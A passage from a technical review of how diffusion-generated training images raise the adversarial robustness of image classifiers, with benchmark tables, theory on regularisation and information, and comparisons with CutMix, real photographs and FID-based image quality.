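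A generator can also bring in assumptions about the data. The lower bound is an average over vectors θ whose coordinates are independent, so it applies to a learner with no information about the structure of θ. Suppose instead that the coordinates come in known groups of four equal values, much as neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. An engineer who knows this can build a generator that averages within each group when it estimates θ. This cuts the error variance by a factor of four, so 16 examples give as precise an estimate of each coordinate as plain averaging gets from 64. A classifier that averages a million of the generator's samples gets the same precision, and its robust error falls from 57% to almost zero. The engineer could have averaged within the groups without generating anything, so the samples serve only to pass the assumption to a training method that can't use it any other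 way.

Xing and colleagues worked out a more realistic case, in which the generator and the classifier learn from the same labelled data. They considered linear regression, where the inputs have covariance matrix Σ and b₀ is the vector of weights that predicts best without an attack. Against an ℓ2 attack, the best weights are

$$b_\varepsilon=(I+\delta\,\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\,b_0$$

where δ depends on the strength of the attack. Take two uncorrelated inputs with variances of 4 and 0.25, each with an ordinary weight of 1, and let δ = 0.5. The robust weights are then 0.89 and 0.33. An input that hardly varies contributes little to the prediction, but its weight is just as useful to an attacker, so a robust learner reduces it most.

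Xing and colleagues proved that every method's worst-case excess robust loss is at least of the order of the error in estimating b₀ or ε² times the error in estimating Σ, whichever is larger.

Σ is much easier to estimate under some assumptions, for example that the inputs have an order, like pixels in a row, and that the correlation between two of them fades with distance. With 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, the usual estimate of Σ has a squared error of order 100/1,000 = 0.1. An estimator designed for fading correlations can reach an error of order 1,000^(−2/3) = 0.01 at one moderate rate of fading. Xing and colleagues noted that adversarial training has no obvious way to use such an assumption, but that a learner can use it in a generator, by fitting a Gaussian with the better covariance estimate and training on samples from it. They proved that with unlimited samples and enough input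 dimensions, the generator then contributes negligible error compared with the pseudo-labels.

This explains how generated images can help without new information, but only for a linear model. A later paper by Xing, *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, analyses the same procedure for two-layer neural networks, which are still far simpler than a WRN-28-10. Diffusion models have assumptions about images built into their architecture and their training task of removing noise, but it is much harder to say how many of the points gained on CIFAR-10 come from them.

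### Generated images and robust overfitting

The other explanation is regularisation, meaning any change to training that discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training set. Wang and colleagues tested whether generated images prevent robust overfitting. They trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, with and without 20 million EDM images, and compared the checkpoint that did best on a validation set with the final one. An epoch was 50,000 images in every run, so runs with equal numbers of epochs processed equal numbers of images.

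| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.57% | 44.89% |
| None | 800 | 88 | 53.13% | 44.58% |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.69% | 63.84% |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.66% | 65.63% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.31% | 67.30% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy fell by almost ten points after epoch 86. With them, it did not fall, and longer training kept improving the network.

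After 400 epochs the two networks were 19 points apart. Early stopping would recover about half of that, since the best checkpoint without generated images reached 54.57%. It doesn't explain the remaining nine points, but they could still come from regularisation in a broader sense, because a network that has to stop at epoch 86 may already have fitted some accidental details and not yet learned useful features that take longer.

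The generated images must regularise the network in some way other than by reducing how often it sees each original. Originals made up a fifth of each batch in the runs with generated images, so each appeared about 80 times in 400 epochs. This is close to the 86 passes at which the plain run was at its best, so reduced repetition could explain why the network overfits less at that length. But in the 2,400-epoch run each original appeared about 480 times, more often than in the plain 400-epoch run, and robust accuracy still did not fall.

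The disappearance of overfitting does not show which view is right. Wang and colleagues also found that, with more generated images, accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images. A regulariser would do this, but so would a larger sample, because more images are harder to fit exactly. In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, real photographs also prevented the late decline.

### Getting more from the original photographs

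A more informative comparison uses regularisation that adds no outside images, generated or real. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined two standard techniques, CutMix and weight averaging. CutMix replaces part of one training image with part of another. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights and uses it as the final network. After each training step, the average kept 99.9% of its old value and took 0.1% from the current weights, so it reflected roughly the last 1,000 steps, or ten passes through CIFAR-10.

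Earlier researchers, including Rice and colleagues, found that augmentations like CutMix did not improve on early stopping. Rebuffi and colleagues also found that CutMix helped little on its own, but that it worked well with weight averaging. The figures below are for a WRN-28-10 with early stopping.

| Changes to the training images | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
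| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Small random shifts | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

Shifting each image by up to four pixels, which is not new data in the usual sense, raised robust accuracy by 11 points without weight averaging. Most published baselines already include such shifts. CutMix improved on the standard combination of shifts and weight averaging by three points. It helped every architecture tested, and raised a WRN-70-16 from 57.17% to 60.07%.

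Rebuffi and colleagues argue that weight averaging works like an ensemble of networks. An ensemble is better than its members if they are about equally good but make different mistakes. They took three snapshots with about the same robust accuracy from a single CutMix run. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot failed under attack on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly. Averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions, because adversarially trained networks tend to be close to linear around each input.

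With ordinary shifts, averaging weights over a longer stretch of training helped only up to a point, because later snapshots had overfitted and lowered the average. With CutMix, a longer stretch always helped. CutMix mainly prevents the decline from overfitting, and weight averaging then turns the stable period into extra accuracy. In a further check, combining the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks gave 56.35%, about four points more than a single network.

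The earlier version of this work allows a comparison with generated and real images. All the networks below used weight averaging.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-28-10 with CutMix | WRN-70-16 | WRN-70-16 with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | 57.50% | 57.14% | 60.07% |
| 1 million from DDPM | 60.73% | 60.73% | 63.58% | 64.20% |
| 500,000 real, pseudo-labelled | 63.05% | 62.06% | 65.88% | 66.56% |

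CutMix alone achieved about half of the gain from DDPM images. In the smaller network, generated images added 6.3 points over the usual baseline but only 3.2 points over the baseline with CutMix. Better training on the original photographs can therefore provide part of the gain credited to generated images. The remainder is substantial, and adding real photographs did better than either CutMix or generated images. The networks with added images also trained for twice as many epochs, but this probably doesn't explain their lead, since Wang and colleagues found that longer training didn't help without generated images.

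CutMix made no difference in the smaller network once DDPM images were added. Wang and colleagues found the same with a million EDM images, where CutMix and four other augmentations gave between 62.81% and 63.30% and ordinary shifts and flips gave 63.35%. These results would be expected if generated images and CutMix do the same job. But CutMix also failed to help the smaller network when the added images were real, which Rebuffi and colleagues attributed to the network's limited capacity. Results from the larger network support their explanation, since CutMix added 0.6 to 0.7 points there with either kind of added image.

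### A theory of synthetic data as regularisation

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, turned the regularisation account into a theorem about ordinary test error. They considered a learner that minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(h,x_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p'}\big[\ell(h,x)\big]$$

The first is the average loss of the model h on N real examples. The second is its average loss on the generator's whole distribution p′, as if the supply of synthetic data were unlimited.

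In the simplest case, regression, they replaced the second loss with a penalty on the distance between the fitted function f and a function g that represents the generator. If g is zero everywhere, this is ridge regression, a form of regularisation that pulls f towards zero. Synthetic data pull f towards g instead, which is better if the generator is reasonably good.

The general proof depends on stability. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the loss of the resulting model on any input, and a stable algorithm cannot have fitted its particular examples too closely. Synthetic data increase stability because the second loss stays the same when a real example changes. Up to constants, the expected test error is at most

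$$R^*+\lambda\,\xi\,W+(1-\lambda)\,C\,\Delta^{2/(d^*+2)}$$

Here R* is the lowest error any model in the class can reach, W is the Wasserstein distance between real and synthetic data, and d* is roughly the number of directions in which real data vary. The factors ξ and C depend on the problem, and Δ shrinks as λ or N grows. More weight on synthetic data reduces the last term but makes the mismatch W add more to the bound. The bound is therefore U-shaped in λ and lowest at an intermediate value. If the generator is perfect, W is zero and the best λ is 1.

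Shidani and colleagues found this U-shape when they trained networks to mark multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. A moderate amount of synthetic data reduced the validation loss and too much raised it, whereas more real scans always helped. The best mixture had about twice as much synthetic as real data. Their formula predicted a ratio of 1.96 from the raw pixel values but 0.12 after the usual rescaling, so its numerical predictions are unreliable.

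Results from adversarial training match the direction of the theory's prediction. Gowal and colleagues' very blurry images helped most when they made up a small share of each batch, whereas Wang and colleagues gave most of the weight to their much more realistic EDM images.

However, the theory does not settle the dispute over information, because it concerns ordinary error and assumes the generator stays fixed when one real example changes. A generator trained on the same examples would change too, so the combined procedure may be less stable than the theorem implies. The brain-scan experiment does not test that case either, because its generator was trained on scans outside the classifier's training set.

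### What generated images change inside the network

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* looked for the effect of generated images on a network's internal representation, the list of numbers from which its last layer chooses a class. The researchers used principal component analysis to order the directions in this representation by how much images vary along them. They kept only the K directions with the most variation and measured accuracy again. The classification dimension is the smallest K that preserves 99% of the original clean accuracy. The robust dimension is the K that gives the highest robust accuracy.

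| WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | Classification dimension | Robust dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| With generated images | 11 | 11 |
| With diffusion features as a training signal | 42 | 22 |
| With both | 15 | 23 |

In the network trained without generated images, robust accuracy was highest with nine directions and fell as more were added. The researchers suggested that attacks disproportionately exploit the less important directions, but this network needed some of those directions for its clean accuracy. In the network trained with generated images, 11 directions were enough for clean accuracy and also gave the highest robust accuracy. The centres of ten classes span at most nine dimensions, so 11 is close to the number a network needs to tell the classes apart.

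The researchers thought this concentration might be related to an earlier finding that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. A network trained on clear, typical examples may rely on a few strong features. They therefore doubted the usual explanation for the success of generated images, and suggested that image quality "might not be the most essential factor".

The evidence for this is thin. The drop from 14 to 11 is small and comes from a single pair of training methods on a single dataset. Robustness also does not require a low dimension, since using diffusion features as a training signal raised the classification dimension from 11 to 15 in networks trained with generated images and improved robust accuracy. The drop is best read as a hint that generated images change which features a network uses, which could happen whether or not they count as a larger sample.

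### Generators with access to more photographs

If generated images help only by regularising the classifier, it should matter little which photographs the generator learned from, as long as its pictures are realistic. If the supply of information is the main limit, a generator trained on more photographs should help much more. Wang and colleagues compared two generators on TinyImageNet, one they trained on TinyImageNet alone and a publicly available one trained on all of ImageNet. They sampled a million pictures of the TinyImageNet classes from each generator and used each set to train a WRN-28-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

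| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| From a generator trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| From a generator trained on all of ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The first generator, a diffusion model limited to the benchmark's own photographs, raised robust accuracy on TinyImageNet by 1.8 points. The second, which used outside photographs, raised it by 9.7 points, so about four fifths of the larger gain came only with those photographs. CutMix, which pastes pieces of the benchmark's photographs together, did as well as the first generator. In experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues, it raised robust accuracy on the same dataset from 21.83% to 23.83%.

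The two generators differed in more than their training photographs. The ImageNet generator may simply have been a better model, and Wang and colleagues gave its images more weight by making originals 20% of each batch instead of 40%. The generator may also have been trained on some of the TinyImageNet test photographs, which would exaggerate its advantage. These differences make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for all eight points.

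Results differed on the smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, images from a generator trained on the benchmark alone added nine points over the best checkpoint without generated images. On CIFAR-100 the gain was about seven points, compared with less than two for CutMix. The information argument allows such gains because it limits only what the best possible algorithm could do with the same photographs. The results probably differ because small, simple pictures are easier for a generator to model from few examples. TinyImageNet pictures have four times as many pixels, and a generator may need far more than the benchmark's own photographs to produce varied and accurate ones.

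## How large the measured gains from generated images are

Generated images add six to nine points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about four on SVHN and two to four on CIFAR-100 in pairs of runs that differ in little else. Such pairs show the effect most clearly because published robust accuracy also depends on the network, the length of training and the loss.

### Comparisons with equal training

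Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with a batch size of 512, once on the original images alone and once with a million EDM-generated images added. Both networks took about 39,000 training steps, because an epoch was 50,000 images in both runs. Adding the generated images raised robust accuracy from 54.37% to 63.35% and clean accuracy from 84.55% to 91.13%. These figures are for the checkpoint in each run that did best on validation images, so the nine-point gain in robust accuracy does not include the late decline from robust overfitting.

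Chance cannot explain a difference of that size. When Wang and colleagues repeated the run with generated images five times, robust accuracy varied by only about 0.12 points. It varied by about 0.39 points across the ten similar networks that Gowal and colleagues trained without generated images. However, the training was equal only for the classifier, and using generated images also required training the diffusion model and generating the images.

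| Dataset and network | Source | Generated images | Robust accuracy without | Robust accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Wang and colleagues | 1 million, EDM | 54.37% | 63.35% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Gowal and colleagues | 1 million, DDPM | 54.44% | 60.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Sehwag and colleagues | 10 million, DDPM | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Sehwag and colleagues | 10 million, DDPM | 48.7% | 55.7% |
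| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | Sehwag and colleagues | 1 million, DDPM | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | Gowal and colleagues | 1 million, DDPM | 56.83% | 60.90% |

The other comparisons isolate the effect of generated images slightly less well. Gowal and colleagues used 400 epochs and a batch size of 1,024, trained two networks for each setting and kept the one that did better on validation images. Sehwag and colleagues added a generated image to the batch for every original, which doubled the training time, and took their CIFAR-10 baselines from published TRADES networks. The extra time probably explains little of the gain, since training longer without generated images does not help.

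Gowal and colleagues say they trained all their networks on the same schedule, but Wang and colleagues list Gowal's SVHN run without generated images at half the batch size and half the epochs of the run with them. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 61.85% robust accuracy on SVHN with a million EDM images, and 64.01% with 50 million images, a batch size of 2,048 and 1,600 epochs.

The choice of generator made more difference on CIFAR-100. A million DDPM images improved Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 by only 2.5 points, to 30.81%, while a million EDM images gave Wang and colleagues 35.65%. Labelling errors may explain part of this gap. The classifier that labelled the DDPM images was 80% accurate on CIFAR-100, so perhaps a fifth of its labels were wrong, whereas the EDM images did not need a labeller.

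### What network size, training and loss add

A larger network improves robust accuracy too, but by much less. The WRN-70-16 has 267 million weights, more than seven times as many as the WRN-28-10.

| Network | No generated images | 1 million EDM images |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.37% | 63.35% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.54% |

The larger network adds two to three points in either column, and the generated images add eight to nine in either row. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the 57.14% is for a network from 2020 that trained for 200 epochs instead of 400. Sehwag and colleagues found a similar pattern with smaller networks. Their ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights and was trained with generated images, had 55.7% robust accuracy, compared with 53.4% for a published WRN-34-20 that has 185 million weights and was trained without generated images.

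Longer training helps only when there are generated images, so its benefit cannot be separated from theirs in this way. The benefit of large batches similarly depends on the images. With five million generated images, Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose from 63.90% at a batch size of 128 to 65.50% at 2,048, whereas an earlier study without generated images had found 128 to be the best size. A record set with many images and long training therefore includes gains that neither would produce alone.

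Better loss functions add little robustness once a network is trained on generated images. In results collected in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, a modified Kullback–Leibler loss called IKL raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 trained on the original images from 55.27% to 57.15%. With 20 million generated images, it raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 only from 67.31% to 67.75%. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of each label, added about half a point in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

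The public RobustBench ranking gives a rough idea of how far better methods can raise robust accuracy without added images. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 entry that listed neither generated nor outside images had 58.09% robust accuracy, about one point above the 57.14% reached in 2020. The ranking omits some stronger results, such as the 60.07% that Rebuffi and colleagues obtained with CutMix and weight averaging, but even that is more than ten points below the leading networks.

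### The best results since 2020

| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million, DDPM | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million, generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | EDM images | 95.76% | 74.97% |

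The first three networks have the same architecture, so the 13.6 points between 2020 and 2023 come from the images and the training. The 2020 network trained for 200 epochs and the other two for 2,000. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, trained for 400 epochs with a million images, already showed 8.4 points of the gain. The remaining 5.2 points came with more images, a larger batch and longer training.

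The 73.71% network, from a study of scaling laws, led RobustBench in April 2026. Another entry adds a step to the same network after training and reaches a higher figure under AutoAttack, 75.28%. But an attack designed to work around that step lowers the figure to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the entry second. The top ten entries all include a network trained with generated images.

Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher figure, which the April ranking did not include, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They replaced the Wide ResNet with a vision transformer that cuts each CIFAR-10 picture into 2×2-pixel patches, and trained it on the EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. The mid-sized version, ViT-B/2, reached 71.31% with 50 million images, a batch size of 1,024 and 2,000 epochs. The WRN-70-16, which has about three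 times as many weights, reached 70.69% with the same number of images, batch size and epochs.

| Transformer | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Most of the improvement from 70.69% to 74.97% therefore came from a larger transformer and five times as much training, with no new source of images. The transformers used a different optimiser, Lion, because the usual one worked badly for them. Lion raised a WRN-28-10's score by only 0.1 points, so the usual optimiser had not held the Wide ResNets back much.

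On CIFAR-100, the best WRN-70-16 trained without added images had 30.03% robust accuracy in 2020. Gowal and colleagues reached 33.49% with DDPM images in 2021, and Wang and colleagues reached 42.67% with 50 million EDM images in 2023. Wang and colleagues' network still led RobustBench in April 2026, when the best entry without added images had 32.52%. Wu and colleagues had by then reached 44.07% with a ViT-L/2.

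### Aligning a classifier with a diffusion model

Generated pictures are only one way to pass on what a diffusion model has learned. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* builds on the ViT-B/2 of Wu and colleagues and adds a second method, diffusion representation alignment. While removing noise from a picture, a diffusion model computes a list of numbers that describes its content. The method trains the classifier to compute a similar description:

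1. Add slight noise to the unaltered training image x, run it through the frozen diffusion model, and record the activations near the middle of the network. Call this description d(x).
2. Run the adversarial example x̂ through the classifier, and take the list of numbers h(x̂) from which its last layer chooses a class.
3. Use a small extra network g to convert h(x̂) into the same form as d(x), and reward the classifier for making the two similar.

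The full loss is

$$L_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(h(\hat x)),\,d(x)\big)$$

where L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, sim is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and λ is 1.2. Because the diffusion model receives the unattacked image and the classifier the attacked one, the extra term favours a description that an attack can't easily change. On CIFAR-10, alignment lengthens training by about 4%. The finished classifier does not need the diffusion model.

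| CIFAR-10 network | Generated images | Robust accuracy without alignment | Robust accuracy with alignment | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 57.71% | +4.6 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% | +1.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% | +0.7 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% | +0.8 |

The figures with alignment are averages of three runs, while those without it come largely from earlier papers. The 72.03% result varied by about 0.18 points between runs, so the gain of 0.7 is probably real but small. Alignment also improved a WRN-28-10 and a ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-100 by 0.6 and 0.9 points, and it produced gains on ImageNet.

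Alignment helps most when there are no generated images, perhaps because generated images already provide much of the same information. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the same diffusion model generated the images and supplied the descriptions. Its training as a generator seems to matter. With a million generated images, robust accuracy was 63.35% without alignment and 64.09% with descriptions from this model, but only 62.62% with descriptions from a similar network trained to classify noisy images. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, gave 63.60%, less than the CIFAR-10 model, even though the CIFAR-10 model was trained on only 50,000 photographs.

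### Generated images against real ones

In 2023, the best network trained with generated images overtook the best one trained with real photographs from outside CIFAR-10. It reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 66.58% for the earlier network, which Rebuffi and colleagues trained with 500,000 pseudo-labelled photographs from Tiny Images. Both networks were WRN-70-16s.

This does not show that a generated image is more useful than a photograph, because the two networks also differed in the amount of extra data and in training. The leading network had a hundred times as many extra images and trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 800. Its training used each generated image fewer than two times on average, whereas the other network's training used each photograph dozens of times. Rebuffi and colleagues also used CutMix, while Wang and colleagues used label smoothing.

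Comparisons with similar numbers of images are closer.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million, DDPM | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| 500,000 photographs | 63.05% | 65.88% |
| 1 million, EDM | 63.35% | 65.54% |
| 50 million, EDM | 67.17% | 70.69% |

Photographs beat DDPM images by more than two points but did about as well as a million EDM images. The EDM runs in the third row used half the epochs and half the batch size of the photograph runs. When Wang and colleagues trained the smaller network for 800 epochs with a batch size of 1,024, it reached 63.96%. With the shorter schedule and 500,000 EDM images, the same as the number of photographs, it reached 62.76%, nearly as high as with the photographs.

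The Tiny Images photographs are an imperfect standard because some showed nothing from the ten classes and a classifier supplied all the labels. New photographs chosen and labelled as carefully as CIFAR-10 might well work better than generated ones. A generator's practical advantage is that it can produce 50 million usable images, whereas Tiny Images held a limited supply of suitable photographs.

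Results for certified accuracy are similar. Sehwag and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 using randomised smoothing and ten million DDPM images, and certified 66.2% of test images against perturbations of ℓ2 length up to about 0.43. The same architecture reached 63.8% with 500,000 extra photographs instead, and 58.6% with no extra images. As on RobustBench, the generated images greatly outnumbered the real ones.

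Generated images can replace the original photographs in adversarial training. Three groups trained networks only on generated images and tested them on real CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Network | Test | 50,000 original photographs only | Generated images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Sehwag and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 48.7% | 53.1% (1 million, DDPM) |
| WRN-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | 54.44% | 58.43% (1 million, DDPM) |
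| ViT-B/2 (Wu and colleagues) | PGD, 40 steps | 56.85% | 73.56% (50 million, EDM) |

Gowal and colleagues explained their result by assuming that DDPM can produce varied, high-quality images in much larger numbers than the training set contains. The generator learned everything from the original photographs, but the classifier does not have to be trained on them. The generator does have to be good, because when Sehwag and colleagues tried six others, all with designs that predate diffusion models, networks trained only on the generated images had between 32.4% and 45.0% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% for the original photographs.

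The gap of nearly 17 points for the transformer is probably too large, because Wu and colleagues tested the final checkpoint instead of stopping early, and the network trained on 50,000 photographs had probably overfitted. When the original photographs were mixed in as a tenth of the data, the WRN-28-10 improved by 2.3 points, to 60.73%, but the transformer improved by only 0.2.

### Why clean accuracy rises too

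In the equal-training comparison on CIFAR-10, a million generated images raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points and robust accuracy by nine. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and researchers often describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The trade-off cannot be the only cause of the loss, because changing the training images improved both.

This is probably because much of the lost clean accuracy comes from a failure to generalise. Without generated images, an adversarially trained network fits nearly all its training images but misclassifies about 15% of unaltered test images. An ordinary network with the same architecture and training photographs misclassifies about 4%. If 50,000 photographs are too few for the harder task of resisting attacks, the adversarially trained network will learn some features that fit the training images but fail on new ones,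 whether or not they are attacked. Generated images make the network less likely to learn such features, and so reduce errors on both attacked and unaltered images.

Clean accuracy does not always rise with robust accuracy, however. In Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, images from StyleGAN2, an older type of generator, raised clean accuracy by up to 3.5 points and robust accuracy by up to 3.7. DDPM images raised clean accuracy by up to 2.1 points and robust accuracy by up to 6.3. On CIFAR-100, DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 by 3.5 points, while clean accuracy fell from 60.86% to 60.46%. Poor pseudo-labels may be a cause, because they harm clean accuracy more directly than stability under attack. With a million EDM images, which came with their own labels, the same architecture had 70.21% clean accuracy.

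A trade-off remains for a fixed set of images. Wang et al. and Wu et al. varied β, the weight of the stability term in the TRADES loss, when training networks with generated images.

| Network and generated images | β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 1 million | 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| | 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| | 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |
| ViT-B/2, 50 million | 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% |
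| | 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| | 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% |

For the Wide ResNet, raising β from 2 to 5 increases robust accuracy by one point and lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Raising it further lowers both. For the transformer, raising β from 2 to 3 increases robust accuracy by only 0.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

It is harder to determine how much clean accuracy models still lose when trained for robustness. The robust ViT-L/2 reaches 95.76%, close to the 96.15% of the ordinary WRN-28-10 that Wang and colleagues used as a labeller, but the WRN-28-10 is much smaller and was trained without generated images. A fair comparison would need an ordinary ViT-L/2 trained on the same images as the robust one, which would probably exceed 96%.

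## How the gain changes with the number and quality of images

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the first half-million generated images. Wang and colleagues compared sets of 50,000 to 50 million EDM images, training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with each set.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
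| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first 500,000 generated images added 8.4 points, and the next 49.5 million added only 1.8. Robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy late in training, shrank from nine points with no generated images to less than one point with 200,000, and disappeared at 500,000.

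### Why the curve flattens

One reason is that the amount of training was fixed. Each run processed 20 million images, about 14 million of them drawn at random from the generated set. A network with 50 million generated images available therefore never sees most of them. Increasing the supply from 20 million to 50 million raises the number of different generated images it sees only from about 10 million to 12 million.

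A large supply of images is more useful when training is longer. In the runs below, Wang and colleagues increased the batch size along with the number of epochs, so the number of images processed doubles from each column to the next while the number of weight updates stays the same.

| Generated images | 400 epochs | 800 epochs | 1,600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.96% | not reported |
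| 5 million | 64.05% | 65.40% | 66.34% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | not reported | 67.14% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | not reported | 67.17% |

Increasing the number of images from one million to five million added 0.7 points at 400 epochs and 1.4 points at 800. Increasing it from five million to 20 million added 0.2 points at 400 epochs and 0.8 at 1,600.

Increasing the set from 20 million to 50 million images barely improved robustness even at 1,600 epochs, although the network saw nearly twice as many different images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the WRN-28-10 having too little capacity to make full use of so large a set. Consistent with this, their larger WRN-70-16 gained more from 50 million images and longer training than the WRN-28-10 did.

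The table slightly understates the gain from increasing one million images to five million, because Wang and colleagues used a classifier to select the one million images but not the larger sets. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) compares sets of one, five and ten million images for networks with provable robustness, and avoids this problem by drawing its one million images at random.

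### Better images from the same generator

A diffusion model produces crude images if it removes the noise in too few steps. Wang and colleagues generated a million images at each of several step counts and trained a WRN-28-10 on each set. They used both class-conditional and unconditional versions of EDM. Images from the unconditional version must be labelled afterwards.

| Sampling steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
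|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Within each version, lower FID was associated with higher robust accuracy. A network trained without generated images reached 54.37%, and adding even the crude five-step images raised this by over three percentage points. Beyond ten steps, the differences were small.

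Fewer images can also give the same robustness if they are better. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with 100 million DDPM images for 2,000 epochs and reached 63.38%. Wang and colleagues matched this with one million EDM images and 400 epochs.

### Where FID goes wrong

FID predicts robust accuracy much less well when the images come from different generators. The unconditional images at 20 steps have a better FID than the class-conditional ones at ten but gave lower robust accuracy, probably because of labelling, which FID doesn't measure. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, StyleGAN2 images had a better FID than DDPM images (2.57 against 3.15), but training with them gave a robust accuracy of 58.17%, compared with 60.73% for DDPM. BigGAN images, with an FID of 13.78, gave 55.99%, less than the five-step EDM images, which had an FID of 35.54.

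Part of the problem is that researchers usually compute FID against the generator's own training images. A generator can then lower its FID by copying those images, but the copies give the classifier no new information. Gowal and colleagues saw signs of slight memorisation in StyleGAN2.

Sehwag and colleagues tested how well FID predicts robust accuracy. They took a million images from each of seven generators, trained a ResNet-18 on each set alone, and ranked the generators by robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images. Ranking by FID instead misplaced a generator by 1.7 ranks on average. Ranking by their proposed measure, ARC, gave the same order as robust accuracy.

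| Generator | Robust accuracy on real images | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC measures how well a classifier can tell generated images from real ones when an attacker may alter both. Without an attacker the test is useless, because even a four-layer network separates real from generated images almost perfectly for every generator. Sehwag and colleagues therefore adversarially trained a separate real-or-generated classifier at each of several perturbation limits ε and measured its robust accuracy R(ε). As ε grows, this accuracy falls towards 50%, the level of guessing, and it falls sooner if the two kinds of image are close together. ARC is the area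 between the curve and that level:

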